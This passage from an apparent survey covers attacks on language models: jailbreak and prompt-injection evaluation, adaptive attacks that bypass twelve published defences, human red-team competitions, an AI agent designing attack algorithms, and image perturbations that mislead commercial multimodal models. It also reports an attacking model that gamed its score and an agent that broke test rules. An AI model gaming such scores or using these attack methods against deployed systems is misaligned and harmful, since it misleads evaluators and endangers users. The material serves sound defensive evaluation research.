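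*CERT-ED* (2024) applies the method to text by deleting tokens, the words or word fragments that a language model processes. *AdaptDel* (2025) lets the deletion rate depend on the input's length. Inserting words can therefore change the rate, so the simple formula no longer applies. For an arbitrary rule for setting the rate, AdaptDel computes a bound for every sequence within a given distance of the input. It samples votes only for the original input, so checking each sequence takes little computation.

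As with images, the certificate guarantees only that the answer stays the same. Inserting "not" into "The film is good" takes one edit and reverses the correct label, so a certificate that covers this edit proves that the classifier gets one of the two sentences wrong. A harmless paraphrase may need more edits than any certificate covers, and the attack on Android malware may too, since borrowed code can add thousands of bytes.

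### When the attacker may write anything

Most research on attacks against language models studies jailbreaks and prompt injections. In a jailbreak, the user tries to make the model produce content that its developer prohibits. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in material that the model reads for a user, such as an email or a web page.

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Position* why attacks that get prohibited content from a language model have no natural distance limit. An image classifier's correct answer depends on the image, so an attack has to stay close to the original to keep that answer the same. But a language model should never produce prohibited content, whatever the prompt, so an attacker's prompt doesn't have to stay close to any original.

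Evaluators limit the attacker's effort instead of the distance. They may cap queries, added tokens or computation. The robustness curve then plots attack success against effort. If independent attempts each have a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is about 63%, so a success rate is hard to interpret without the number of attempts.

These budgets aren't interchangeable. GCG, a common gradient-based attack, uses 256,000 queries (500 steps of 512 each) to find a 20-token string. Nasr and colleagues allowed their search attack 800 queries. They argue that an evaluation should give the attacker ample computing power, since a defence that a cluster of processors can break in a day isn't secure in the way that good encryption is.

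### Who decides that an attack succeeded?

Harmful answers are harder to recognise than wrong labels, so researchers usually have a second language model judge them. Rando and colleagues describe three ways this distorts results. Many judges count any answer that isn't a refusal as a success for the attacker, even if it is harmless or useless. Adversarial inputs can also fool the judge. Finally, a defence that filters outputs with a model similar to the judge can get a nearly perfect score, because both models miss the same harmful answers.

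Suppose an attack truly succeeds on 2% of the prompts, and the judge misses 10% of the harmful answers and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones. The measured success rate is

$$0.02\times0.90+0.98\times0.05=6.7\%,$$

more than three times the true rate. Repeated attempts make this worse. If an attacker tries 100 harmless variants and the judge's errors are independent, the judge flags at least one of them more than 99% of the time.

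An automated attack will also exploit flaws in the score it is trying to raise. In one experiment by Nasr and colleagues, the attacking model learned to repeat a string many times, which raised the score without revealing anything about the defence. The researchers therefore checked all successful attacks by hand.

Prompt injections are easier to judge if the attacker's goal is an action, because a program can check whether the model sent an email or deleted a file. But in the competition that Nasr and colleagues ran for human attackers, the automatic check sometimes failed, and people had to decide disputed cases.

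### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

Nasr and colleagues tested twelve defences, most of whose developers had reported attack success rates close to zero. The defences fall into four groups:

- Spotlighting, prompt sandwiching and RPO add text to the prompt. Spotlighting marks the trusted parts, sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted material, and RPO adds a protective text found by optimization.
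- Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign train the model on examples of attacks.
- Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Model Armor use a separate detector.
- Data Sentinel and MELON run a hidden test to see whether the untrusted material changes the model's behaviour.

The researchers attacked the defences with gradients, reinforcement learning, a search in which a language model rewrites earlier attempts, and human attackers. For each defence they chose the methods that seemed most likely to work. They consider gradients unreliable for text and used them only on RPO, where the gradient attacks succeeded 96% of the time.

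Reinforcement learning attacks succeeded in 98% of tests against RPO and in all tests against Circuit Breakers and StruQ. They also bypassed Data Sentinel every time, although its developers had reported that it missed almost no attacks. The search succeeded 96% of the time against MetaSecAlign, compared with 2% for fixed attacks.

The table gives results for AgentDojo, a benchmark in which a model uses tools such as email and calendars. The fixed attack is a standard text supplied with the benchmark. Nasr and colleagues ran both attacks on 80 scenarios.

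| Defence | Ordinary tasks completed, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Fixed attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search, GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 75% | 28% | 99% | 47% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 73% | 21% | 95% | 69% |
| Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% | 81% |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 49% |
| PromptGuard | 72% | 26% | 94% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% | 56% |
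| MELON | 58% | 0% | 89% | 71% |

On GPT-5 Mini, the search succeeded on 75% of the scenarios without a defence, while the fixed attack never succeeded, with or without one. Testing with the fixed attack alone would therefore have made the model look safe. PIGuard held up best with Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it reduced the share of ordinary tasks the model completed from 74% to 39%.

Nasr and colleagues write that prompt-based defences add no robustness. Their results for Gemini 2.5 Pro support this, but Spotlighting reduced the attack success rate on GPT-5 Mini from 75% to 47%. That difference is too large to be chance on 80 scenarios. They expect a larger budget to raise that rate, which is plausible but untested.

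With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the median successful search needed between 13 and 46 queries, depending on the defence, so an evaluator with a budget of ten queries would have missed more than half of the successes.

The study left out defences in which the model plans all its actions before it reads any untrusted material. Injected text can't change such a plan, so the attack would have been certain to fail in most of the scenarios. These defences come closest to a certificate, but they work only for tasks that the model can plan in advance.

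### What human attackers added

More than 500 people took part in the competition, which had 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes. They beat every challenge. At least one person succeeded on each of the 29 scenarios that the search had also attempted, while the search succeeded on 69% of them.

This comparison favours humans, because up to several hundred people attempted each scenario and the search ran only once. Three participants attempted all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded on 75% of them, and the search did better than the other two. The search was therefore about as effective as one skilled person, and the perfect human score came from many people trying different ideas.

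The share of submissions that succeeded is less informative. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, it was 9.3% without PromptGuard and 23.8% with it. A detector that blocks some inputs can't plausibly make attacks more than twice as easy, so the difference more likely reflects who took part and how often they submitted. Some participants were beginners, and others sent many similar attempts.

### Has the problem become harder?

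Rando and colleagues argue that research on adversarial attacks now deals with problems that are harder to define, solve and evaluate than those of image classifiers. They point out that after a decade of work, researchers haven't solved even the simple problem of small ℓp changes.

Attacks on language models are harder to search for automatically than attacks on image classifiers. For image classifiers, a program that follows gradients finds better attacks than any person could. But text can't be changed in arbitrarily small steps, and nobody can write "harmful" as a loss function. Researchers therefore optimize a substitute, such as the probability that the answer begins with an agreement to help. The best attacks on language models often come from people, so a developer can't estimate the worst case just by running a standard program.

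Defences against jailbreaks also can't be certified, because a certificate needs an exact statement of what the attacker may do and what must not happen, and neither is precisely defined for jailbreaks. Studies are harder to compare because companies update their models without announcing it, so a result from one month may not be reproducible the next.

The argument is strongest for jailbreaks. It is weaker for prompt injections that aim at a definite action, because their success is easier to judge and defences that set the plan in advance can provide some guarantees. The claim that automated search lags behind people is the part most likely to become outdated, because search programs keep improving.

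### Attack algorithms designed by an agent

*Claudini* (2026) describes an attempt to automate attack design. The researchers gave an AI agent a library of more than 30 published attack algorithms and their results. The agent repeatedly wrote a new algorithm, tested it and used the result to plan the next one. Every algorithm had the same limits on computation and on the number of tokens it could add. The agent looked for algorithms that work on many models, whereas agents in AutoAdvExBench try to break particular defences.

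The first target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an OpenAI model that classifies messages as safe or unsafe. The researchers tested the finished algorithms on 40 harmful requests that the agent had not seen. The best published algorithm made the model accept 48% of them. The agent's algorithms from two independent runs reached 75% and 80%.

The second target was the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta-SecAlign, which was trained to resist prompt injections. The agent developed its algorithms on three unrelated models, and the researchers then tried them on Meta-SecAlign with 50 new instructions. The best one succeeded every time, while the best published algorithm succeeded 82% of the time after automatic tuning. All these attacks need full access to the model's weights, so the success rates don't apply to models whose weights companies keep private.

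The agent mostly combined and tuned known methods. Late in one run it began breaking the rules of the test, which raised its score during development but did not help on the unseen requests. The researchers argue that a new defence should at least survive attacks developed by such an agent, which would be a stricter minimum than a fixed set of prompts.

### Small image changes against deployed models

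Many language models now accept images, which gives attackers a continuous input and lets evaluators set a limit on pixel changes again. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) tested six commercial models available in the spring of 2026, including GPT 5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They used public CLIP models to alter the images, usually within an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, and then transferred the images to the six models without using those models' weights.

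These attacks differ from jailbreaks because they make the model misread an image rather than break its rules. The model's answer matches its misreading, so training it to refuse harmful requests doesn't help. When shown altered photographs of eight well-documented historical events, the models described the events as fake in 37.5% to 100% of trials.

The clearest measurement used 90 images, made by altering photographs of ten public figures to resemble each of the other nine. Claude and GPT refused to identify people, which left four models.

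| Model | Failed to name the right person | Named the attacker's chosen person |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.2 | 96% | 54% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 88% | 49% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 96% | 36% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84% | 22% |

As with image classifiers, causing any error was much easier than causing a specific one. In another test, three image generators refused requests to redraw explicit photographs. After small changes to the photographs, they accepted 70% to 100% of those requests, depending on the model and the kind of image the attack imitated.

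The results depend strongly on the budget. At 4/255, the customary limit for ImageNet, the attacks almost never made a model name the chosen person. These were transfer attacks, which are much weaker than attacks with access to the weights, so their failure isn't evidence that the models are robust at 4/255. Even at that budget, an altered picture of a watch made most of the models reverse a shopping recommendation.

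Images with prominent text were harder to attack, probably because the models read text well. The medicine packages in the study needed a budget of 32/255. Zhang and colleagues also acknowledge that the changes can be visible even at 4/255 or 8/255. An attentive viewer may notice them, especially in a high-resolution image. But someone spreading a false story needs to fool only some viewers and can test many versions privately before posting one.
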